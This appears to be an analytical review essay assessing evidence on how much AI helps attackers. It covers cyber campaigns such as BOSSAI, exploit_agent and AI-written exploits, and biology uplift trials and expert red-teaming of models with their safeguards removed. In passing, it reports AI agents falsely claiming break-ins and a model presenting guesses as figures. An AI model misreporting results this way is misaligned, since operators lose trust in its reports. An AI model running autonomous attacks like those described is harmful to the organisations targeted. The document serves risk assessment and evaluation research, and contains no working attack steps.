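The group got information it shouldn't have had, so the operation wasn't a complete failure, but it would be wrong to say that the group took over a government server.

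AI's contribution is hard to measure. Chen reports that 209 of the 6,360 files showed strong signs of AI-assisted creation. Talos describes the evidence on the other 97% as mixed or inconclusive, or as pointing to possible AI assistance, so AI may have helped make some of those too. Many files on such a server are also password lists and logs, which attackers would have no reason to ask a chatbot to write.

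ThreatRoundup attributes the scale of the attacks to AI in its title, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The group also used ordinary scanning software, which can cover hundreds of thousands of addresses without AI. The group broke in through known flaws that software makers had already fixed, and attack programs for at least one of these flaws were publicly available. AI may have made it quicker to adapt such programs to many kinds of server, but the files contain no comparison with a group working without AI.

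Unit 42 reconstructed a different attacker's operation, in which the AI's work is easier to separate from the human's. An AI agent looked for targets and launched attacks without human help, while the attacker also broke into systems by hand. Unit 42 attributes the "confirmed impact" to the manual work. A report that mentioned only the autonomous agent and the successful break-ins would wrongly imply that the agent was responsible for them.

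### Sorting confirmed results from claims

Talos also used AI models in its own investigation. Its researchers first ran ordinary scripts that reduced about 15 gigabytes of data to a summary of about one megabyte. At this stage they separated confirmed events from unconfirmed output from the attackers' scanning tools. They then used AI models to help link programs to their logs and build timelines, and checked the results against the original files.

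Chen reports that the models did well at describing what had happened and explaining why a step failed. They were more likely to go beyond the evidence when judging the attackers' intent or whether AI had written a file, so those conclusions needed much more human review. A report on AI misuse depends most on these two conclusions, and an investigator who leaves them to a model risks trusting its output too readily, as the attackers did.

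### BOSSAI: twelve agents and hundreds of targets

*BOSSAI* (2026), by the security company Acronis, describes an operation in which AI tools were often wrong about whether their attacks had succeeded. The attacker, based in Taiwan, used a system of 12 AI agents called BOSSAI against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis had more than 90,000 files from the attacker's server, including the agents' conversations and victims' data.

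*Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agents got into, or collected data from, about 10 of these organisations. *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives more detail on the universities. The table combines the two accounts.

| Target | What the agents did | What the evidence shows |
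|---|---|---|
| Taipei emergency dispatch system | Collected case records | Records taken for seven districts |
| Taipei ambulance patient records | Found them open to anyone | Exposed, but theft uncertain |
| Supplier of dispatch technology | Logged in, then tried to gain further control | Access to at least 18 database tables; the further attempt failed |
| National disaster-response centre | Reported a critical flaw | The flaw did not exist |
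| National fire agency login page | Guessed passwords | No confirmed access |
| Fire departments in five cities | Scanned their systems | No confirmed break-in |
| Three Thai universities | Exploited flaws in their websites | Data taken from all three |
| Two more Thai universities | Found similar flaws | Flaws confirmed, no confirmed theft |

If Acronis had relied on the agents' reports, it would have counted a nonexistent break-in route at the disaster-response centre. Lagonsin writes that more than half of the high-severity and critical findings from one of the tools were false, so anyone who trusted its reports would have counted more than twice as many serious flaws as it had actually found. Claude's false reports to the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign caused the same problem.

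Accounts of the patient records, which included heart readings and video from inside ambulances, show how a claim can get stronger as people retell it. Acronis's summary lists medical data among the material confirmed stolen, but The Hacker News points out that Acronis's detailed account describes the records only as exposed. Lagonsin's article repeats the stronger claim near the top and the weaker one further down.

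Even "about 10" may cover different things. In Mexico the operator mostly collected names, addresses and phone numbers in bulk, some of them from a directory website. That can harm the people listed, but copying a directory is different from breaking into an emergency service.

Acronis thinks AI gave one person "significantly greater reach and operational capacity" without necessarily making him more sophisticated. This is plausible, since few people could investigate hundreds of organisations by hand. But he had to carry results from one agent to another himself, and the agents produced more material than he could manage. Commercial models mostly refused to help with the attacks, so he relied on weaker ones he ran himself. A fair estimate of uplift would have to subtract the time he spent on false leads and compare him with someone using the same ordinary hacking tools without agents.

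### What the police added

Twelve days after Acronis published, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau announced that it had also been investigating the same system. According to *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體* (張, 2026), the bureau suspects three hackers of using BOSSAI since April to steal emergency dispatch information, including reports of cardiac arrests. It says they sold the information to funeral businesses, which rushed to the scene to offer families their services before competitors arrived.

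*非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (詹, 2026) reports that the case came to light because one of these businesses got into a violent argument with a family in September. Investigators searched homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan on 12 and 13 November, and 台灣大紀元's *駭客竊資售殯葬業者 兩駭客遭羈押* reports that two of the hackers are in detention. No court has yet tested these allegations.

If the police account is right, Acronis learned a lot from the files alone. It placed the attacker in Hualien and suspected that he wanted money. But it didn't know about the buyers, and it was highly confident that he worked alone. The police account has three suspects, but that doesn't necessarily prove Acronis wrong, since one of them could have run the agents while the others did something else.

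Recovered files may not show whether an attack succeeded. Acronis found no confirmed access through the national fire agency's login page, but prosecutors say the hackers got into the agency's systems and those of Taoyuan's fire department. The hackers may have got in another way, or at a time or from a computer that the recovered files don't cover. Acronis's finding accurately described the files, but a reader who concluded from it that the attack had failed may have been wrong.

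The Hacker News also noted that the Taipei data consisted of case records, not live ambulance tracking. Even so, a time and a street may be enough for a funeral business that wants to reach a family first. The files showed what the attackers took, but its value only became clear because there was a buyer. By the police account, the attack succeeded. Neither account establishes whether the hackers could have got the same records without AI.

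### Who leaves their files behind

Most of this evidence exists because attackers made mistakes. Talos acknowledges this about its collection of conversations. CyberInsider reports that UAT-10147 accidentally exposed the contents of its server to the public. Acronis's researchers first took the BOSSAI server for a badly configured development system. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a similar find from ransomware attackers who had targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

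Attackers who protect their servers and delete their logs are much less likely to appear in studies like these. If they are also better at breaking in, recovered files will make attackers look less successful than they are. Suppose 50 careless groups each break into 1% of their targets, 50 careful groups each break into 10%, and all of them attack the same number of targets. The true average is 5.5%. If investigators recover files from ten of the careless groups and one of the careful ones, they will calculate an average of 1.8%.

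The bias could also run the other way. A group that attacks for months from many servers has more chances to leave one open than a beginner who gives up after an afternoon. Recovered files may therefore include too many large operations and too few failed attempts. Someone who is careless about their own server can also be very good at attacking other people's, so we can't assume that everyone in these studies was incompetent.

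Attackers who rely heavily on AI may be more likely to make these mistakes. Someone who has a model set up their servers without understanding the result could easily leave one open, and would then be more likely to appear in a study of how attackers use AI. That would make heavy reliance on AI look more common among attackers than it is, and might make it look less effective.

Symantec's evidence came from the victim's side, so it didn't require an open server, but it still relied on attackers being careless enough to leave a model's comments in their scripts. The BOSSAI case is unusual because investigators reached it by two separate routes, an exposed server and an argument over a funeral. Checking how many attackers found through police work or victims' reports also appear in recovered files would give a rough estimate of how many are missing from those files.

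## AI-written exploits: one stopped before use, many that did not run

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. UAT-10147 used exploits for flaws that software makers had already fixed. A zero-day exploit is more dangerous because it targets a flaw the software maker doesn't yet know about, so there is no fix to install. On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which criminals had a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI.

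The exploit worked against a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. It was meant to get an attacker past two-factor authentication, the extra check that follows a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Google says prominent cybercriminals had teamed up and planned to use the exploit on a mass scale. Google told the vendor, which has since fixed the flaw.

### The evidence that AI helped

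Google had the criminals' script but no conversation with an AI model, so it had to judge from the code's style whether AI had written it. The script had many explanatory comments like those in tutorials, a layout like a textbook example, and a made-up severity score that looked official. The score is probably the best of these clues. Many human programmers write tidy code, but a criminal has little reason to invent a rating for a flaw that nobody else knows about.

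Google Threat Intelligence Group has "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. But according to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, Google had yet to determine whether AI found the flaw. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the second seems closer to the evidence. Comments in a script can show whether AI wrote it, but not whether AI found the flaw. Google also argues that AI models are good at spotting this kind of flaw and that conventional tools often miss it. That makes discovery by AI plausible, although people find such flaws too.

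How much uplift AI gave the criminals depends on whether it found the flaw. If it did, they may have gained an attack they would otherwise not have had, but if a person found it, AI may have saved them only a few hours of programming. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told CyberScoop that the criminals had a "strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". A group with that record might well have found or bought another zero-day without AI.

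Hultquist also said that for every zero-day Google can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there" (Axios, *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*, 2026). This is a reasonable guess, because an attacker can delete the comments before using a script, but nobody has seen these cases, so their number is unknown.

### What the interruption prevented

Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. Much of the coverage dropped the "may". The OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, states that Google's intervention "prevented the attack". Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Observed Using AI to Develop Zero-Day for the First Time* opens by reporting that criminals used AI to exploit a zero-day "successfully", then explains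 that Google and the vendor closed the flaw before anyone could exploit it.

Google's wording is better because it allows for the possibility that the criminals abandoned the plan or used the exploit on a few systems before Google found it. Google hasn't said how it found the exploit, so outsiders can't tell whether the attack was hours or months away.

The flaw was real, and the vendor learned of it from Google. It is less certain whether the exploit worked. Google writes that the script "enables" its user to get past the check, but does not mention a test in its description of the case.

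It is hard to estimate how many systems the exploit would have compromised, because the criminals also needed a valid username and password. Suppose 20,000 organisations use the tool and the criminals hold working logins for 5% of them, or 1,000. If 40% of those have turned on two-factor authentication, the exploit lets the criminals into those 400 systems. They can enter the other 600 with the logins alone, without the exploit.

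If the attackers had logins for 1% of the organisations, the exploit would open 80 systems, and with logins for 20% it would open 1,600. Google hasn't named the tool, so outsiders can't look up how many organisations use it, and the number of stolen logins is also unknown. Any estimate of the damage averted would therefore be mostly guesswork.

In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), Hultquist says that extortionists' best option is to use a zero-day widely at once, because they have to reveal themselves to their victims, which makes it hard to keep using the flaw for long. This makes it more likely that the criminals would have carried out their plan soon. The vendor would also probably have learned of the flaw soon after the attacks began, which would have limited the damage.

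Fixing the flaw didn't necessarily end the danger either, because the criminals could still have tried the exploit on anyone who hadn't installed the fix.

A campaign that nobody stopped in time gives some idea of the possible scale of such attacks. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a separate campaign against PaperCut that began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations. The security company GreyNoise tracked this campaign, and the attackers are thought to have built their exploits with AI. In one case, they went from first gaining access to controlling the organisation's network within minutes.

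So a campaign of this kind can reach hundreds of organisations. The PaperCut figure can't be used as the number of victims Google saved in May, because PaperCut is different software with different flaws, and "hit" may include organisations that the attackers targeted without getting in.

### Hundreds of exploits for two PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a website's server. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that people published hundreds of supposed exploits over the next few days, but that most of these didn't work and probably came from AI models.

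The flaws themselves were dangerous. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that security researchers at a company called Calif had built working exploits earlier in the year, with some help from AI. AI therefore contributed to working exploits and probably also to hundreds that failed. The Calif researchers had months to work before the flaws became public, while whoever posted the later exploits had days. The researchers' expertise and extra time may explain much of the difference, although nobody has tested this.

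Several security companies also saw attempts to use the flaws before the fixes came out, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*. Amazon recorded one on 17 October but couldn't determine whether it would work against real systems, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026).

Whittaker writes that a wave of mass website hacks was "largely averted" and that Calif's exploits were capable of taking out more than two thirds of the web. That figure is close to the share of websites that run PHP, which are all exposed to some degree. How many would have been hacked depends on how each site is set up, how fast its owner installs the fix, and how many attackers have a working exploit.

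It is also unclear what averted the hacks. The fixes must have helped. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The poor quality of the exploits may also have given defenders more time. Taking the sites offline also did harm, because visitors lost access even if no attacker ever got in.

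### Why counting exploits misleads

Hundreds of purported exploits for the PHP flaws appeared in a week, but most didn't work, so the count mainly reflects how easy it has become to produce something that looks like an exploit. If AI lets ten times as many people post a plausible script, the count could rise tenfold while the number of working exploits stays the same.

Counting the working exploits would be better, but still not very informative. Suppose one flaw attracts 400 exploits, of which two work, and another attracts three, all of which work. The first flaw looks over 100 times worse by the raw count and slightly less bad by the count of working exploits. In practice the two flaws may be about equally dangerous, because attackers need only one working exploit and anyone can copy it.

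For the same reason, a high failure rate isn't very reassuring. Small chances of success add up over hundreds of tries, as with the espionage campaign's many targets. They add up more slowly if people using similar AI models get similar mistakes.

A count of files is also weak evidence of intent. The people who posted the PHP exploits may have included researchers, people who wanted attention, and people who planned to attack websites. Even broken exploits can do some harm, because defenders have to spend time finding out that they don't work.

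Google also counts the zero-days that attackers have exploited, which avoids most of these problems because broken scripts aren't counted. Otto reports an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026, and 22 in August 2026. This is better evidence that the danger is growing, though August is a single month and investigators may be getting better at noticing attacks. The figures don't show how many victims each flaw led to, or how many of the attackers used AI.

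### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026 Google described a system it calls exploit_agent, which turned up on an exposed server along with data taken from victims. The system follows security updates to popular web software, uses several AI models to work out what each update fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it. According to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), it can launch an attack without asking a person for approval.

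The vendor has already published a fix, so these aren't zero-days. The possible victims are people who haven't installed the fix. Riley reports that Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use AI this way than to hunt for zero-days.

Accounts differ slightly on how much ran without a human. Otto describes an intrusion that AI carried out with no human involved at any stage. The sentence he quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting flaws. The server also held scripts for later steps, such as guessing passwords and exploring a victim's network, but neither Otto nor Riley makes clear whether the AI or a person ran them. People built the system and connected it to the models, so "no human" applies only to the individual attacks.

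The victims seem to have been mainly French websites in media, entertainment and education. Russian comments in the system's files suggest that its user speaks Russian, but Google hasn't named a group or a country. One comment is an instruction to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat", which sounds like an AI assistant addressing its user. If so, the comment shows what language somebody used with a chatbot, which is weaker evidence than a programmer's own notes.

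Sources differ on whether the attacks succeeded. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that the attacker had automated the process as far as gaining "unauthorised access to organisations". In the same article, Craig Costello, a professor at Queensland University of Technology, refers only to "an attempted break-in". Vanderlee's statement deserves more weight because she has access to Google's evidence, while Costello is commenting from outside. exploit_agent probably got into at least some of its targets.

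The press accounts don't give the number of victims or failed attacks. They also don't establish that the data on the server came from the automated attacks. It could have come from the password-guessing scripts, or from a person working by hand, as in the operation where Unit 42 traced the confirmed damage to the human rather than the AI agent. Records linking a particular automated exploit to a particular victim's data would settle this, and Google may have them.

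It is also unclear how much uplift exploit_agent would provide. A skilled person can study a security update and write an exploit for the flaw it fixes, so exploit_agent's advantage would be doing this faster and for more programs at once. That advantage could be large if the system attacks people in the first hours after a fix comes out, before they have had time to install it. But it would shrink if most of the exploits failed, as the PHP ones did. The speed also has a drawback, because systems that act without restraint leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

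The other attacks Google describes in the same report were less autonomous. One attacker used a freely available AI hacking framework during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector, and another customised a similar framework to scan organisations in Asia for weaknesses. Riley says these frameworks automate separate steps of an attack. Scanning an organisation is an attempt to find a way in, and doesn't show that the attacker found one.

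### Verdicts that go out of date

In its September 2026 report, Google said it had not observed fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets. Ten weeks later it reported exploit_agent. A year before that, some of the malware families it listed were still experimental. The September finding was accurate when Google published it but was no longer true by the end of November.

This change may partly reflect a change in what Google could see. exploit_agent might already have been running in September on a server that nobody had found. But there are also good reasons to expect the answer to "does it work?" to change quickly.

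An attacker can replace the AI model without rebuilding the rest of the system. Because exploit_agent was connected to several models, a version that failed in the summer could start working in the autumn if its owner switched to a stronger one. In the PromptLock tests, encryption worked much more reliably with the larger model.

Attackers can also test and repair what the AI gives them. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google says the resulting collection would be impractical to manage without AI, but it gives no comparison with a team working by hand. Other attackers tested AI tools on deliberately vulnerable practice systems. An exploit checked this way is much more likely to work than one posted online within days of a fix, so the failure rate of the PHP exploits is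 a poor guide to what a group like APT45 can do.

However, the change hasn't gone steadily in one direction. After the PaperCut flaws became public in August, researchers, including some at the security company Huntress, used AI to produce working exploits within a day. Two months later, most of the PHP exploits failed, though the models hadn't become worse. Some flaws are harder to exploit than others, and the people at Huntress probably knew more than many of those posting PHP scripts. An exploit can also stop working when its target installs a fix.

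One of the PHP flaws shows the risk of relying on an old assessment. Greig reports that it dates back to a 2024 security audit, when nobody knew how to use it to run code on a server. That assessment fit the evidence at the time, but it made the repair seem less urgent. PHP's small security team also disagreed about how to fix the flaw without breaking other software, and work stalled and restarted for months. By the time the fix came out in October 2026, Calif had a working exploit and somebody else was already attempting an attack.

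## Biology: laboratory trials and expert red teams

Most of the evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from trials in which volunteers do harmless laboratory work, and from experts who read plans and judge whether they would succeed. Researchers can safely test a software exploit on a spare computer, but they can't release a pathogen to find out whether a plan would have worked, and making one to check would itself be dangerous. Biological attacks are also very rare, so there is nothing like Google's monthly count of exploited zero-days to learn from.

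Judging a biological weapons programme by its aims and budget can greatly overestimate the harm it will do. In the early 1990s the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo set out to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and scientifically trained members, and it released material in and around Tokyo several times. Nobody is known to have died from those releases, and investigators learned about them only after the group killed more than a dozen people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. We can't infer from this one failure how often a similar group would fail today, with or without AI.

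### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who have AI with similar people who don't. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and AI models. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and someone who doesn't know which group each person was in scores the results.

Random assignment addresses a problem seen in the attack on the American retailer, where a more skilled person may have taken over on the day the intruders seemed to be using AI. A skilled volunteer is equally likely to land in either group, so with enough volunteers a large difference in results is probably due to the AI. The internet group also provides the baseline that nearly every real case lacks.

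A trial testing whether people could make a dangerous virus might ask them to produce a harmless one instead. Scoring is most reliable when based on a measurement, such as the share of cells still alive, because nobody has to guess whether the work would have succeeded.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences.

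All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous requests switched off. Neither group received training in laboratory techniques. Participants were told what each task should achieve, but they had to work out a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and deal with their own mistakes. They could try each task as often as they liked.

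The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The middle three were the trial's "core" because they model the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) |
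| Grew cells successfully, counting only people who attended nearly every session | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) |

The preregistered main measure was completion of the core tasks, and AI made no detectable difference to it. But there were only nine completions in total, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

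Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result for growing cells looks more favourable to AI. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among regular attenders. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. But the researchers compared the groups on five tasks, which makes it more likely that at least one comparison would look good by chance. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the tasks, and the internet group did better at the fifth, assembling DNA.

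Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks, an analysis they added after seeing the low completion rates. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because if more people in one group start a task, that group will tend to be ahead at every later step too.

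AI probably helped a little, but there is no sign that it turned novices into competent virologists. Participants with AI came to think it was less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Better results on a computer

Many specialists had expected a larger effect, because AI models were already doing very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an essay by one of the trial's authors published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

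*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on computer-based biology problems and found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the accuracy rates is about 3.4. The two groups did about equally well on only one test, a long written one on virology.

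Together, the studies suggest that AI helps novices much more with answering questions than with laboratory work. But they differed in participants, tasks and time limits, so the gap between 3.4 and 1.4 isn't a precise measure of how much less AI helps in the laboratory.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. If tacit knowledge explained the whole gap, better AI advice would make little difference to a novice.

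Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They concentrated on one part of the DNA task that needed no manual skill, deciding which of the supplied materials to combine and how. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 participants with AI had asked for the right materials but only 12 had gone on to complete the task, so most seemed to have failed in the hands-on lab work.

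The participants' notebooks showed that many had asked for several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 56 had made a choice that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). According to the transcripts, the AI models had often given incorrect advice.

The 41% may be too high, because people who made the right choice may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might have made different mistakes even with better advice. Still, the reanalysis is good evidence that the models caused some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these errors and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is plausible, but testing it requires giving novices the newer models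 in a laboratory.

Active Site is working on a new study of novices in 2026, according to *Active Site*, MATS's description of research places there for people in an AI safety training programme. Active Site had published no results by early December. The 2025 trial therefore remains the best public evidence on novices in a laboratory, although the models it used are more than a year out of date.

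### How experts grade a plan

In a typical biology red-team study, people write plans for an imaginary attack, and specialists score each plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

In RAND's 2024 study, an early example, fifteen teams planned biological attacks on paper, some with only the internet and others with an AI model as well. AI made no statistically significant difference to how viable the plans were, according to the summary in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). With only fifteen teams, the study could have detected only a very large difference, and the models dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

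Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger study of an unreleased model. They recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, about 139 of them in biology. The biology participants had each taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some participants planned with only a search engine and others with the AI model. Another group wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI in a second session, so the researchers could separately measure whether AI helps people start a plan and whether it helps them improve one.

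Two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or policing graded each plan, without knowing whether its author had used AI. If their scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points for a probability, another expert also graded the plan. The study then averaged the scores. This rule is sensible, but an average can hide disagreement. A plan that one expert gives a 5% chance and another a 45% chance can end up with the same score as a plan that both put at 25%.

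In 19% of the biology plans written with AI, the experts thought the model's instructions were at least as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD. But on each question, the more sceptical group of experts gave the average plan little chance of success, with a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. The study found no "material uplift" in biology but did find some for radiological weapons, so the method can detect an effect. Amazon then added safeguards to the model and tested it again.

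AI may have given some uplift despite the finding of "no material uplift", because the study set a demanding standard. AI had to raise the same score for both new and revised plans, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. If AI raised the average chance of success from 1% to 8%, an attacker would be eight times as likely to succeed, but the increase wouldn't count as material on that measure because it is seven percentage points rather than the required ten.

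The study also used a strict correction for multiple comparisons, which reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend more lenient corrections for uplift studies, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They also recommend reporting results with and without the correction, so readers can see which findings it removed.

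The percentages should be treated with caution because nobody carried out any of the plans, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' estimates are projections. If the 2.6% were literally correct, two or three of the 94 biology plans written with AI would have caused mass casualties, but the experts may not have meant the figure that precisely. Few people can reliably distinguish a 2% chance from a 0.2% chance of something they have never seen happen, even though the first is ten times as likely.

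### What the 2026 system cards report

AI companies publish the results of their own tests in system cards, documents that accompany new models. For its September 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model. They mostly worked with a version with its safeguards removed, so the results show what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user can get from it.

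Each expert rated uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search and 4 meant it gave rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Biologists who had also tested the previous model, Mythos 5, thought the new one was no better or slightly worse.

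Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. With so few reviewers, the result depends heavily on who takes part. One reviewer may ask better questions than another, or may already know so much that the same answer is less useful to them.

The experts rated most of their scenarios as largely feasible. But they had helped write those scenarios, and there was no comparison group working without AI, so their "uplift" scores are opinions about how useful the model was.

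Anthropic also had some of its staff with scientific backgrounds try a similar exercise. Reviewers rated their plans as only marginally feasible because of gaps in the laboratory work and practical matters. Anthropic reports that the model tended to start with optimistic plans, present guesses as figures, and correct itself once someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of the errors. An expert red team may therefore overestimate what a novice could achieve, because the experts correct the model's mistakes as they work.

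In a related exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the teams with a plant disease specialist from those with a general microbiologist. The plant disease specialists still scored slightly higher on average, partly because they noticed technical details that the model had missed. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise did not test this, because all five teams had the model.

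Anthropic tested its next model, Mythos 5.2, with larger groups. Mowshowitz (2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*) quotes the November card's finding that 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have done their task in 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that the same reports would have taken 15 working days to produce without AI, compared with an estimated 8.4 days for reports written with another recent Claude model. Yet no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If the graders are right, AI saved these people a lot of time writing plans that probably wouldn't have worked.

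An earlier Anthropic trial had a similar result. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's spring 2026 system card, people who used Claude Mythos Preview for a virology exercise made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used an older Claude model. Cutting errors by about a third is a clear improvement, but a plan with four critical errors is still likely to fail, because any one of them might be enough to stop the work.

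OpenAI's most recent card puts more weight on what a model can do by itself. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. In another, an outside company measures how much of a simulated laboratory project involving harmless organisms the model can carry out alone. Using unpublished results is a smart choice because the model can't have seen the answers in training. But neither test includes a person, so neither measures uplift, and a simulated laboratory may leave out some of the difficulties that the Active Site novices couldn't overcome.

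Google has used expert judgement in a more limited way. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, the company asked specialists whether an early Gemini model could accurately answer 50 hostile questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. An accurate answer is some help to an attacker, but it doesn't show that the attacker could use it or couldn't have found it in a library.

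Companies also have to weigh conflicting results. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test where human experts averaged 0.22, and it exceeded Anthropic's threshold for concern on both of the company's long virology tasks. Anthropic still concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to develop new kinds of weapon, largely because it had poor judgement and lacked original ideas. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the decision, points out that it rests mostly on exercises with human participants. Those exercises are closer to a real attack than a written test, but they are small and difficult for outsiders to repeat.

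In June 2026 Anthropic had been less reassuring about the previous model, writing that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It now restricts access to the strongest biology abilities of both models. Anthropic thinks a model that can't replace a world-leading specialist could still help a capable group considerably.

### Whether good plans lead to working attacks

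Sceptics argue that paper exercises exaggerate the danger, because someone may write a good plan and then fail in the laboratory. The Active Site trial supports this view, since 144 of its 153 participants did not complete the core tasks. Some automated scores may not reflect laboratory success either. Anthropic plans to stop reporting one of its DNA design tests because a design could pass without being biologically functional, or fail despite being valid.

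Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory work at SecureBio and argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The trial also gives them some support, since more than half of the people without AI grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard for anyone without a teacher. But most of those who grew cells didn't complete all three core tasks.

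Both sides mostly argue about novices. A trained biologist already has the practical skills and might need help only with an unfamiliar specialty, where AI's strength in answering questions would be more useful. METR's essay warns that the Active Site trial directly addressed only one kind of threat. It calls for pilot studies with experts, although experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

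### How far a null result reassures

A trial that finds no significant effect may have used models that were too weak. According to METR's essay, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models during it. Any trial that takes this long will describe models that people have already replaced. METR suggests running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the faster written tests run between trials. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical version of this idea that would predict a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary tests. Both proposals depend on a roughly stable relationship between test scores and laboratory results, and so far there is very little data on that relationship.

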